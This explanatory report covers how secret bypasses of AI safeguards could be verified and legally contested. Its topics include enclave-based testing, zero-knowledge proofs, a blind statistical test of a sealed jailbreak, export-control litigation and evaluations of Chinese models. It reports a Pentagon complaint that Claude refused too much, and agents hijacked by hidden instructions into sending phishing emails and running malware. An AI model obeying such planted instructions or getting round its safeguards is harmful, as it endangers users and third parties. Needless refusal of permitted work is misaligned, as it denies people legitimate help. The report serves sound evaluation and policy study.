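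Researchers have paid more attention to protecting the developer's secrets than the tester's. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) criticises proposals that give testers deep access to a model but keep the model on the developer's servers, because the developer can then see the tests.

The simplest way to keep the testers' prompts secret is for the developer to promise not to log them. But testers can't verify this promise, and an engineer could break it by mistake. Testers could instead use ordinary accounts and mix their prompts with harmless ones, but this hides only who is asking, and a classifier may flag the important prompts anyway.

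A tester who runs the model on their own computers keeps the test out of the developer's logs. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model, but developers of closed models rarely hand over the weights. Trask, Messing and colleagues write in *Double Blind Evals* (2026) that they know of no outside evaluator who has received unencrypted frontier weights to keep a test secret. They propose running the test inside a computer that neither the tester nor the developer can look into.

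### Tests inside secure hardware

A secure enclave is a protected environment on a computer whose chip encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the company operating the machine can't read it. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip and publishes a certificate that vouches for it. The chip can then sign a hash of the software running in the enclave. This signed record, called an attestation, lets outsiders check that they are dealing with a genuine chip and the software they expect. A test can then go as follows:

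1. The developer and the tester agree on the software and on which results may leave the enclave.
2. One of them starts the enclave, for example on a rented cloud computer.
3. Each side checks the attestation for itself.
4. The developer sends in the model and the tester sends in the prompts, both encrypted.
5. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

Either side can hide parts of its code from the other if software in the enclave confirms that the hidden parts use only approved operations, none of which can send data out.

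UK AISI and Anthropic tried an early version with OpenMined, which develops privacy software. They used OpenAI's old GPT-2 model and a biology dataset, both public, in place of secret ones. The evaluation took less than two hours once the model and dataset were in the enclave, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025).

The 2026 trials by Trask and colleagues used a method meant to hide test prompts from the company whose model is being tested. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, tested Google's proprietary model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with private prompts that no model had processed before, on subjects such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. Singapore's AI safety institute, a government body, also used the method to test the model, with its own private prompts about harmful content.

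But these trials still required the testers to trust Google, which supplied the model, ran the cloud computers and verified the attestation. Gemini also relies on proprietary code that the testers couldn't fully inspect. AVERI knowingly accepted this, but an intelligence agency protecting a source might not. Both sides also have to trust the chip makers, because anyone who obtained a chip's secret numbers could fake an attestation.

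The trial with AVERI ran on a single Nvidia processor, but testing the largest models would need many linked machines. Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review are now a bigger obstacle to such tests than computing costs. A developer and a government could agree on legal terms and complete the code review before any dispute, but not in the 90 minutes Anthropic reportedly had.

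To test a bypass this way, the developer would have to put its safety classifiers in the enclave along with the model. The two sides would also have to agree on what the enclave releases. If it releases only the number of successes, the technique stays well hidden. The developer could judge the capability gain better if it also saw the model's answers, but an answer may repeat enough of the prompt to reveal the technique.

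### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the evidence for it. *Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023) presents a system that produces such proofs for software flaws. The person who found the flaw and the checker both have the program's code. The system turns the code into a huge set of equations that can be solved only if some input triggers a certain kind of flaw, such as writing outside the memory set aside for a task. The finder has such an input, perhaps a malformed image file, and proves to the checker that it solves the equations by exchanging messages with them.

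The checker learns the type of flaw and an upper limit on the number of steps needed to trigger it, but not the input or the faulty line of code. A vendor could no longer accuse the finder of bluffing, though it would still need more information to fix the flaw.

Cuéllar and colleagues tested the system on three flaws that were already public. Proving the flaw took less than four minutes for a small image converter and 82 minutes for FFmpeg, a widely used video program. For Heartbleed, a flaw the NSA was accused of hiding, the proof took almost 37 hours, and the two sides had to exchange 460 gigabytes of data.

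A model bypass is much harder to prove this way. A government would need the developer's weights and classifiers to write the equations, and developers keep both secret. The equations also need an exact definition of failure, which exists for a memory error but not for a dangerous answer. Scale is another obstacle, because the Heartbleed proof covered about 1.3 million steps, while a large model performs billions of calculations for each word it writes.

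Researchers have applied zero-knowledge proofs to AI mainly to let developers prove things about their own models. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) discusses proofs that a hidden model meets a standard, such as a level of accuracy, on a given test. With the method in *NanoZK* (2026), a developer can prove that an answer came from the model it announced. This could help a government confirm that it tested the right version, but it doesn't hide the tester's prompts from the developer.

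In March 2026, Google used a zero-knowledge proof to support its claim about a secret attack. Its researchers had designed circuits that would greatly reduce the computing resources a future quantum computer would need to break elliptic curve cryptography, which protects many cryptocurrencies. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* explains that the proof let outsiders verify the claim without seeing the circuits. The proof showed that a checking program had run a secret circuit on 9,024 random inputs, found its answers correct and confirmed the computing resources it needed.

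*We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how, in April, the security firm Trail of Bits forged a proof of a better result than Google's. The firm found bugs in Google's checking program and wrote a fake circuit that exploited them. The program certified that the fake used none of the most resource-intensive operations, compared with at least 2.1 million for Google's circuits. Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims still stand. The cryptography correctly proved that the program had accepted the fake circuit, but the program should have rejected it.

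Google's secret lasted about two months before André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, read the team's earlier papers and worked out circuits that needed similar resources. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026), a member of the Google team, gives several reasons why such secrets don't last. Announcing a hidden solution attracts people to the problem, assures them that it can be solved, and lets criminals and spies know whom to threaten.

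Gidney now favours publishing openly, which is better advice for attacks that need a computer nobody has built yet than for a bypass that works today. But even announcing that a secret bypass exists will encourage others to look for it, however well the government proves its claim.

### A blind test of a secret bypass

Officials could show that a bypass works by using it on tasks the developer chooses. Before seeing the tasks, they put the method into an automated program and give the developer the program's hash, so they can't secretly change it later. The developer picks 20 tasks that its safeguards block, each with a clear sign of success, such as retrieving a hidden code from a practice network.

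A neutral examiner first sends the tasks to the model without the bypass and confirms that it refuses all of them. The examiner then runs the sealed program once on each task, in an enclave or closed facility so that the prompts don't reach the developer's ordinary logs. The examiner also gives the same tasks to other available models for comparison.

Suppose the comparison models solve each task with a probability of 10%, and the sealed method solves 8 of the 20. At 10%, a model would solve two on average. The chance of exactly *k* successes is C(20, *k*) × 0.1^*k* × 0.9^(20 − *k*), where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* tasks out of 20. Summing this for every *k* from 8 to 20 gives the chance of solving at least eight, which is about 0.04%, or one in 2,400. The developer could hardly attribute the result to luck, and would have good evidence that the bypass exists and gives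 attackers more help than the comparison models do, without having seen the technique.

This conclusion depends heavily on the 10% figure:

| Comparison models' true success rate | Average number solved out of 20 | Chance of solving 8 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 0.04% |
| 20% | 4 | 3% |
| 30% | 6 | 23% |
| 40% | 8 | 58% |

The examiner has to measure the comparison rate over many attempts, because a model with a true rate of 20% will solve two or fewer of the 20 tasks about a fifth of the time with one try at each, and so look like a 10% model. Both sides' methods also need the same number of tries. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts has a 41% chance of solving a task within five tries, so it would solve about eight of the 20 without any bypass.

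The calculation also assumes that the tasks are independent. If several depend on the same trick, the method may solve them all at once, which would make eight successes weaker evidence. With only 20 tasks, the method's true success rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 64%.

Either side could try to rig the test. The developer might choose tasks that are too hard for any model or that the bypass doesn't cover, so a low score wouldn't prove the officials wrong. Drawing the tasks at random from a larger agreed pool would make this harder. Officials might hide ready-made solutions in the sealed program or have it consult a human expert. Fresh tasks make ready-made solutions much less useful, and the examiner can prevent the program from consulting an expert by cutting off every outside connection except the one to the model.

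### Testing a repair

After the developer builds a fix, the examiner can run the sealed method again. If it fails in all 300 independent trials, the developer can say with 95% confidence that it now succeeds less than about 1% of the time, because a method with a 1% success rate would have about a 4.9% chance (0.99^300) of failing every trial. When no trial succeeds, the upper limit on the success rate is roughly three divided by the number of trials, so showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a success.

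If the technique failed in all of about 300 trials, that would support Anthropic's figure of over 99% for its repair of Fable 5. But a repair that meets this standard can easily fail the test. If the technique still works 0.5% of the time, it has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 trials. The two sides could instead allow one success in about 475 trials, which would support the same figure.

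The trials also have to be independent. If the developer's system blocks the examiner's account after the tenth attempt, the remaining 290 failures are weak evidence about the classifier, since a real attacker could open a new account.

A successful test covers only the technique in the sealed program, and altered versions may work much more often. The examiner can prepare some altered versions, keep them from the developer and report how often each one works. If the developer built its fix from a general description without seeing the original prompts, a good result is more convincing because the developer can't have simply blocked their exact wording.

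## How can a company contest an order that rests on evidence it cannot see?

A sealed test or a joint examination works only if officials agree to it. If they refuse, a company has to go to court to see the evidence against its product. US courts have repeatedly told the government to hand over unclassified evidence, but they let it withhold classified evidence and usually defer to its judgement about danger. Suing is harder still under export law, which the Commerce Department used against Fable 5, because Congress exempted export decisions from ordinary court review.

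### The legal basis of the June order

Commerce sent its "is informed" letter under the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what American companies may send abroad. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) doesn't have to publish such a letter or invite comments first, as it might have to for a general rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that BIS has often used these letters to stop chip exports to particular customers in China, but calls the breadth of this order unprecedented because it covered every foreign national anywhere in the world.

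According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited two provisions. The first, section 744.22 of the regulations, concerns military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But the order also covered citizens of allied countries, and the letter did not explain what military-intelligence use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 would have. The second, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. It fits a new AI model better but still concerns exports, so the order depends on whether Anthropic was exporting anything.

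### Is using a hosted model an export?

When a customer abroad uses Fable 5, the model's weights never leave the servers. The letter still treated this use as an export, both as sending the model out of the country and as "releasing" it to foreigners inside the United States.

Harvard Law Review finds the second theory a considerable stretch. BIS has usually treated a release as the transfer of something that reveals the technology, such as source code, and in 2016 it wrote that merely potential access doesn't count. It has also treated cloud computing as a service that the regulations don't cover. Commerce could reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers to huge numbers of questions. Anthropic would find this argument awkward to dismiss because it has often warned about distillation itself. But engineers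 can also reconstruct something like a program's source code from the finished program, and the regulations still don't treat giving a foreigner the finished program as a release.

The regulations exempt software that is already widely available, and Anthropic could plausibly rely on this exemption, according to the article. But it couldn't easily claim both that it has distributed the software widely and that its customers never receive it.

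Rozenshtein suggests that the order could also rest on the model's individual answers, which might count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. That could cover a working exploit but not spreadsheet help. The government could then justify blocking all foreign use only by showing that Anthropic's safeguards failed to separate the two, so its legal argument would depend on the disputed bypass. He also points out that in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. This suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it, although legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power that an agency claims.

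The order was on firmest ground with Anthropic's foreign employees who could reach the weights themselves. For ordinary customers, its legal basis was doubtful.

### What a court may review

A doubtful legal basis doesn't guarantee a win in court. People who sue a federal agency normally rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges set aside a decision that is arbitrary or lacks evidence. The agency must file the record behind its decision, so the judge and usually the company can read it. The Export Control Reform Act exempts export decisions from those provisions, which removes the claim that would most directly have tested the evidence about Fable 5.

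Three main claims remain:

| Claim | What the company has to prove | How secrecy affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Officials exceeded their legal powers | They broke a clear and specific limit in the law | Little, because the argument is mostly about what the law means |
| The company had no fair hearing | It lost a protected interest without notice and a chance to reply | Officials may have to share unclassified evidence, but can withhold the rest |
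| Officials were punishing speech | Its protected speech was a motive for the order | A great deal, unless officials reveal their motives in public |

The first claim is narrow because the company must show that Commerce violated a clear and mandatory limit. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend a Chinese textile company's listing on an export blacklist because the company was unlikely to meet that standard. In 2025 the Supreme Court compared claims of this kind to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. Commerce's reading of "export" could therefore survive even if a judge thought it was probably wrong.

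The two constitutional claims are harder to bar, because the Supreme Court has long required a very clear statement from Congress before treating such claims as barred. Against the second claim, the government could argue that nobody has a protected right to export. Anthropic could answer that the order also damaged its reputation and disrupted its domestic business.

A company can also appeal within the Commerce Department. Under the department's rules, appeals go to Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, which issues the letters. Kessler told a House committee in July that the Fable 5 order had gone through no interagency review and did not need one, S&P Global reports. Applications for export licences, by contrast, also go to the State, Defense and Energy departments. Anthropic would therefore have had a wider formal review if it had applied for permission to serve foreign customers than it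 got when Commerce cut them off. White House and Treasury officials took part in the June talks, but their involvement was a poor substitute for a review because they were among those pressing Anthropic to act.

Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to Kessler's approach of making policy through private letters instead of public rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before funding more enforcement. Kessler replied that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security".

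### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

The first company to challenge the order in court was Legion LegalTech, an American maker of software for lawyers and an Anthropic customer. It sued in Washington on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) summarises the complaint. Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and had built its product around the model, and it believed the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act. It also argued that the model's answers were "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some economic sanctions.

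Commerce lifted the controls a week later, and Legion then dropped *Legion Legaltech v. United States*, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. No judge ruled on whether using a hosted model is an export.

Legion might have been able to continue its lawsuit. In 2024 the Supreme Court let a man keep suing the FBI after it had taken him off the No Fly List, because the government hadn't shown that it wouldn't put him back. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls on Anthropic, which would have supported a similar argument. But Legion had its product back, and pursuing a ruling on principle would have cost it money.

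### What US courts make the government disclose

The leading case on secret evidence about a company is *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014). In 2012 Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, bought four wind farm projects in Oregon near airspace that the US Navy used. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a panel of federal agencies, objected, and President Obama ordered Ralls to sell them. The law barred courts from reviewing the president's decision, but the D.C. Circuit held that Ralls could challenge how the government had reached it. The government had to tell Ralls what it planned to do, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply, though it could keep the classified evidence secret. The two sides settled in 2015, and no court decided whether the wind farms were a threat.

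The same court applied this rule in August 2026 to Hesai, a Chinese company that makes laser sensors for cars. The Pentagon had put Hesai on a public list of "Chinese military companies", which hurt its reputation and shut it out of some government contracts. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, Judge Garcia (2026) wrote that these two harms together entitled Hesai to see the unclassified evidence and respond before the Pentagon made its decision final. Officials can postpone these steps only if they show a "particularized" need. The Pentagon had argued that advance notice would help companies hide their ties to China, but it couldn't explain how that concern applied to Hesai, which already knew it was on the list.

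The Pentagon also argued that Hesai hadn't identified any evidence that would have changed the result. Garcia rejected this too, partly because Hesai couldn't tailor its reply to evidence it hadn't seen.

If Anthropic had been able to use the ruling in June, Commerce would have had to show the company the unclassified part of the risk evaluation, or explain specifically why the danger was too urgent to do so first. Officials' belief that worse bypasses were close might have justified acting first, but a judge could have asked for its basis.

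But the court left Hesai on the list while the Pentagon went back to provide the missing steps. A developer could win a similar ruling and its model could still remain offline.

Some courts expect the government to share more than its unclassified evidence. In 2012 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled in the case of an Oregon charity whose assets the Treasury had frozen. It held that the Treasury should have tried to offset the secrecy, for instance by providing an unclassified summary or letting a lawyer with a clearance read the documents. But it also concluded that these failures had not affected the outcome, so the charity gained little from the ruling.

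In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the government gave the judges classified filings that TikTok's lawyers could not read. The Supreme Court based its decision only on the public record. Justice Neil Gorsuch welcomed this, writing that secret evidence raises obvious constitutional concerns. TikTok still lost because the court accepted the government's public case about Chinese access to Americans' data, but the company knew which arguments had defeated it. Commerce's letter to Anthropic, by contrast, gave no reasons that a judge could have weighed in public.

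### Anthropic's "supply chain risk" cases

The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 also explicitly allows secret evidence. It lets an agency exclude a technology supplier that it considers a security risk. The supplier can challenge the exclusion in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days, and the government can show the judges classified material privately. Before an exclusion, the supplier normally gets notice and a chance to reply, but the agency can postpone both if it finds an urgent national security interest.

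The Pentagon used this law and an older procurement law against Anthropic in March 2026, after the company refused to let it use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Challenges under the two laws go to different courts, so Anthropic sued in both California and Washington, and the courts disagreed.

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on 27 August. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a four-page memorandum contained the government's entire rationale. In it, the government warned that Anthropic could switch off Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic explained that it can't reach a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. Lin concluded that Anthropic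 could easily have corrected the mistake if officials had told it about their concerns beforehand. The company learned the factual basis for the government's decision only through the lawsuit.

The government filed its whole record on the court's public docket, so secrecy doesn't explain why officials failed to ask. Lin also found that the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for criticising the government. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had threatened to use a law that would have treated the company as essential to national security. The Pentagon also kept negotiating a contract after calling the company a threat.

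Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under the 2018 law by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority relied on other facts. Restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users, and a dispute over an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. The court also held that the process was fair to Anthropic because the Pentagon notified it promptly and then let it contest the decision.

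Anthropic argued that the Pentagon's reconsideration in June could not make up for the missing hearing. According to MLex's *Anthropic says DOD 'decision' can't substitute for pre-decisional process* (2026), the Pentagon now said its decision had never depended on what Anthropic could do to a deployed model, which the company found implausible. One good reason to hold the hearing first is that an agency that learns of its mistake after acting may look for another justification to keep its decision.

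The judges also disagreed about what a "supply chain risk" is. The majority considered only what a supplier does, so it did not require hostile intent. Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that Congress meant deceptive acts by "nefarious actors". CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that a supplier could now be considered a risk for openly enforcing a contract. This is a particular concern for AI developers because safeguards are designed to make a model refuse requests. The Pentagon objected in March that Claude refused too much, and Commerce objected in June that Fable 5 did not refuse enough.

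Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, it argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

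### Mozilla's attempt to learn about a flaw

As the target of an order, Anthropic could at least go to court, but Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, tried to learn about a secret flaw through someone else's criminal case.

In February 2015 the FBI took over Playpen, a hidden website for sharing images of child sexual abuse, and ran it for about two weeks. Visitors used Tor Browser, which conceals a user's location and shares much of its code with Firefox. The FBI exploited a flaw in the browser to get visitors' internet addresses from their computers. Prosecutors then charged many people, including Jay Michaud, a school administrator in Washington state.

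Michaud's lawyers asked for the FBI's full code so that they could check what it had done to his computer. In February 2016 Judge Robert Bryan ordered the government to provide it, and the government asked him to reconsider. On 11 May Mozilla applied to join *United States v. Michaud*, saying that nobody outside the government knew whether the flaw was in Mozilla's code. If the judge ordered the FBI to describe the flaw to the defence, Mozilla wanted to be told 14 days earlier so that it could protect its users.

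The next day, Bryan withdrew his disclosure order after officials explained their reasons to him in private. He then rejected Mozilla's request as moot, because the defence would no longer get the information, and told the company to take its concerns to the government. But he decided that Michaud could not have a fair trial without the code, and later that month he excluded the evidence the FBI had gathered with it. In March 2017 prosecutors dropped the case, telling the court that disclosure was "not currently an option". They kept the right to bring the charges again if that changed, and never told Mozilla in court what the flaw was.

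Because Michaud had a right to a fair trial, the government had to choose between keeping its secret and pursuing its case. Mozilla had no comparable right, even though the flaw could have affected many Firefox users, and the VEP gave it no say either. An AI developer would be in Mozilla's position if an agency kept secret a way to bypass its model's safeguards. If prosecutors charged the developer with violating an export order, it would have a defendant's rights and might force the government to make the same choice. But few companies would test this, since a wilful violation can lead to 20 years in prison.

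### British closed hearings

British courts have a formal procedure for handling evidence that one side can't see. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, a judge in a civil case can hold part of the hearing without the company and its lawyers. A special advocate, a barrister with a security clearance, reads the secret evidence and argues for the company's interests. The advocate can talk freely with the company before reading the evidence, but afterwards needs the court's permission to communicate with the company about the case.

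The company may also get an outline of the case against it, called a gist. In 2009 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that terrorism suspects placed under strict restrictions called "control orders" must be told enough about the allegations to give their special advocates useful instructions. In a dispute over a model, a gist might identify the version officials tested and the kind of harmful output they obtained.

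A special advocate could then ask how often the technique worked and whether officials had tried weaker models. When US judges read secret filings alone, nobody can ask those questions on the company's behalf. But special advocates have long complained that they can't in practice call expert witnesses, and a barrister can't judge a bypass without technical help. The advocate also couldn't show the evidence to the engineers who know the safeguards best. The British system would suit these disputes better if a cleared specialist could work with the advocate and run tests.

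A company can get such an order overturned, as the Iranian bank Bank Mellat did in the UK. In 2009 the Treasury barred British financial firms from dealing with the bank because of suspected links to Iran's nuclear programme. The Supreme Court reluctantly held a closed hearing and found that the secret material made no difference. In 2013, almost four years after the order, the court overturned it because the Treasury had given the bank no chance to respond beforehand and because it couldn't justify singling out one bank when others posed a similar risk.

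### Deference, error and favouritism

Judges have good reasons to defer to security officials. They can't see everything an intelligence agency knows, and wrongly lifting an order may do permanent harm. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, when the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend Anthropic's exclusion in April, it weighed the Pentagon's needs during an active military conflict against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". A danger to hospitals or power stations would weigh even more heavily against a company's lost sales.

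Officials are not equally expert in everything they decide. An intelligence agency may be the best judge of whether a hostile group wants to attack power stations, but it has no such advantage in knowing how Anthropic's software works, as the memorandum in the California case showed. The dispute over Fable 5 involved both kinds of question. Courts could reasonably give officials some leeway in forecasting whether more dangerous bypasses would soon appear. But anyone with access to the weaker models could test whether they could write the same exploit, so a judge had little reason to take either side's word for it.

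Secrecy also makes favouritism harder to detect. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities, and that Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Officials' explanation was that no other model had reached the level of Mythos. Both the suspicion and the explanation are plausible, and outsiders cannot choose between them when the order is a private letter without reasons. Just Security suggests that Commerce could end the speculation by publishing the nature of the threat, what a developer must do to have an order lifted, and whether other models have similar weaknesses. A court could then ask, as in Bank Mellat's case, whether officials had treated similar companies alike.

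A judge should therefore defer on the forecast but insist on seeing how officials established the technical facts, in a closed hearing if necessary. This would rarely stop the government from acting in an emergency, because the judge could leave the order in place for the few days a test takes.

### Why a company might settle

The strongest reason for a company to settle is that court cases take so long. Hesai sued in May 2024 and won its ruling 27 months later, by which time the Pentagon had listed it again. Anthropic's case in Washington took more than six months even on an expedited schedule, whereas the controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days.

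A judge can suspend an order while a case continues, as Judge Lin did with one of the two designations in March. But in June Anthropic would probably have had to seek a suspension from the courts in Washington, which had refused it one in April. It would also have been challenging a national security order under a law that leaves judges little to review. Even an early win might not have lasted, since Commerce could have issued a new order with better reasons.

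Anthropic also had a reason to negotiate. It wanted Fable 5 back, and Commerce wanted a better classifier and more access to future models. A judge could have cancelled the order but couldn't have arranged that exchange. Rozenshtein adds that the government had reason to hurry, because a long ban on a leading model could have shaken confidence in the American AI industry. Anthropic stayed out of Legion's lawsuit and referred reporters to an earlier statement thanking the administration for working to resolve the matter quickly, according to Traders Union's *Legion LegalTech challenges U.S. order that cut Anthropic model access*.

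Fear of angering officials is a weaker reason not to sue than it may appear. Anthropic was already suing the Pentagon when Commerce agreed to lift the controls, and Lin noted that the government was discussing work with Mythos while defending the designation. A company can also use a lawsuit to press for the unclassified evidence while it negotiates.

By settling, Anthropic gave up its chance to learn what was in the government's risk evaluation. It also left other developers without a ruling on whether Commerce can use an export licence to shut off a hosted model.

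## What changes when the government and the developer are in different countries?

During the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic could send engineers to Washington, and it could have sued in an American court. If the US government makes a secret finding about a Chinese model, or the British government makes one about an American model, the developer may have neither option. Its own government may also forbid it to cooperate. A foreign government can still examine an open-weight model without the developer's help. There is also precedent for inspections funded by a foreign company, as a Chinese company paid for Britain to inspect its products for years.

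### What a border takes away

The United States normally gives security clearances only to its own citizens, so a foreign developer can't send its engineers to examine a classified method of bypassing its safeguards. US officials can show the evidence to an allied government, which can vouch for it, as Britain did for the American warning about encryption in December 2026. However, an American ally's assurance is unlikely to persuade a Chinese developer.

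A foreign company can sometimes use American courts, as the Chinese sensor maker Hesai did. But the D.C. Circuit held in 1999 that a foreign organisation with no property or presence in the United States has no constitutional right to due process there. A developer that only posts its weights online for Americans to download might have no such right. Its home courts can't help much, because they have no practical way to make an American agency produce evidence.

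Trade rules can obstruct even a friendly warning. Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, is on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, so American companies need a licence to send it technology covered by US export rules. The department added the telecommunications company Huawei to the list in 2019. That September, The Wall Street Journal reported that FIRST, an international forum where security teams exchange warnings about flaws, had suspended Huawei because of the restrictions. Published information is generally exempt from export controls, so an American researcher may find it legally safer to publish a bypass of a listed company's model than to report it privately, although coordinated disclosure recommends the opposite.

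Since September 2021, China has required companies that learn of a flaw in their network products to report it to the industry ministry within two days. It also forbids anyone to pass an unpublished flaw to a foreign organisation other than the product's maker. It isn't clear whether a bypass of an AI model's safeguards counts as such a flaw, but a US official who describes one to a Chinese developer should expect the Chinese government to learn of it. If the technique also works on American models, the official has good reason not to tell the developer.

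Both sides also have less reason to believe each other. In July 2026, Chinese technology companies refused to meet visiting advisers to the US Congress, according to Razdan (2026), in *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*. The visit came as the US was accusing Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, of improperly using Anthropic's models.

### The request to keep new models from British testers

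Even close allies can lose access to each other's models. The June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 covered every foreign national so, as written, it would have required Anthropic to get a licence to let UK AISI's staff check the repaired safeguards. By July, the White House was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*).

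On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico's sources were a senior US official and a person familiar with the matter, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

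The senior official gave Politico two reasons. The government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and it wanted to go first "because they're American companies". The official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The first reason makes sense for a model that can find flaws in government networks, since defenders need time to fix them. It justifies a short delay, but it isn't evidence that UK AISI had mishandled anything.

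Anthropic appeared to comply, having kept Mythos 5.1 from the institute. It announced that only some US organisations could use the model and that it was working with the government to extend access to more partners. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that, in the space of a month, Anthropic had declined to submit two models. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model.

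The restriction lasted less than three weeks after it became public. On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision and that American developers could again give UK AISI early access. The White House and the two developers did not immediately comment (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026)). *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that the British government was meanwhile preparing to push for tougher AI security and international regulation.

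The public learned of both the request and its reversal from unnamed officials, and the government seems to have published no criteria for either. A developer that complies with such a request can't ask the British institute for a second opinion on an unreleased model when it disputes an American finding. It could refuse, but Anthropic's experience in June showed that the Commerce Department could act against a company that resisted.

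### What CAISI found in Chinese models

The US government has been much more open about its findings on Chinese models. CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and has since tested several others. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the most detailed account of safeguards. UK AISI and CAISI worked together on one Chinese model and published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

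| Model and date of publication | Testers | Subject | Some main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | CAISI | Capabilities, cost, security, censorship | With a common bypass, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests; US models answered 8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | CAISI | Capabilities, censorship | Solved 40% of one set of hacking tasks; GPT-5 solved 73.5% |
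| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | CAISI | Capabilities, cost | About eight months behind the leading US models |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | CAISI | Capabilities, security, safeguards | Refused most openly malicious hacking requests but none of 10 exploit-building tasks |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI | Cyber capabilities | Averaged 17 of 32 steps in a simulated network attack; the best US models averaged 28.5 |

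The DeepSeek evaluation also tested hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on leading US models. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.

CAISI tested the safeguards of GLM-5.2 by downloading the weights and running them on its own servers. The American models in the same comparison ran with the safeguards that ordinary customers get, including classifiers. Z.ai could fairly object that CAISI compared a bare model with complete services, and CAISI warned that tests of Z.ai's own service might give different results. But anyone can run GLM-5.2 without that service, so the bare model is the relevant one for estimating what an attacker could do. The result is less useful to a business that wants to know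 how safe Z.ai's hosted product is.

The hacking part of the safeguard test used only 30 requests. If a model answers three of them, and the requests are a fair sample, its true answer rate could be from about 2% to 27%. Thirty requests are enough to distinguish a rate of 94% from one of 8%, but not to rank two models that both refuse most requests.

### Could outsiders repeat the tests?

Outsiders can repeat part of CAISI's work. They can download the same weights, and CAISI lists its main settings. They can also use ExploitBench, a public test of how well a model turns a known flaw into a working attack, and the 30 public bypasses that CAISI tried on its hacking requests. But the hacking requests and the main hijacking test are private, so outsiders can check the capability scores more easily than the findings about safeguards.

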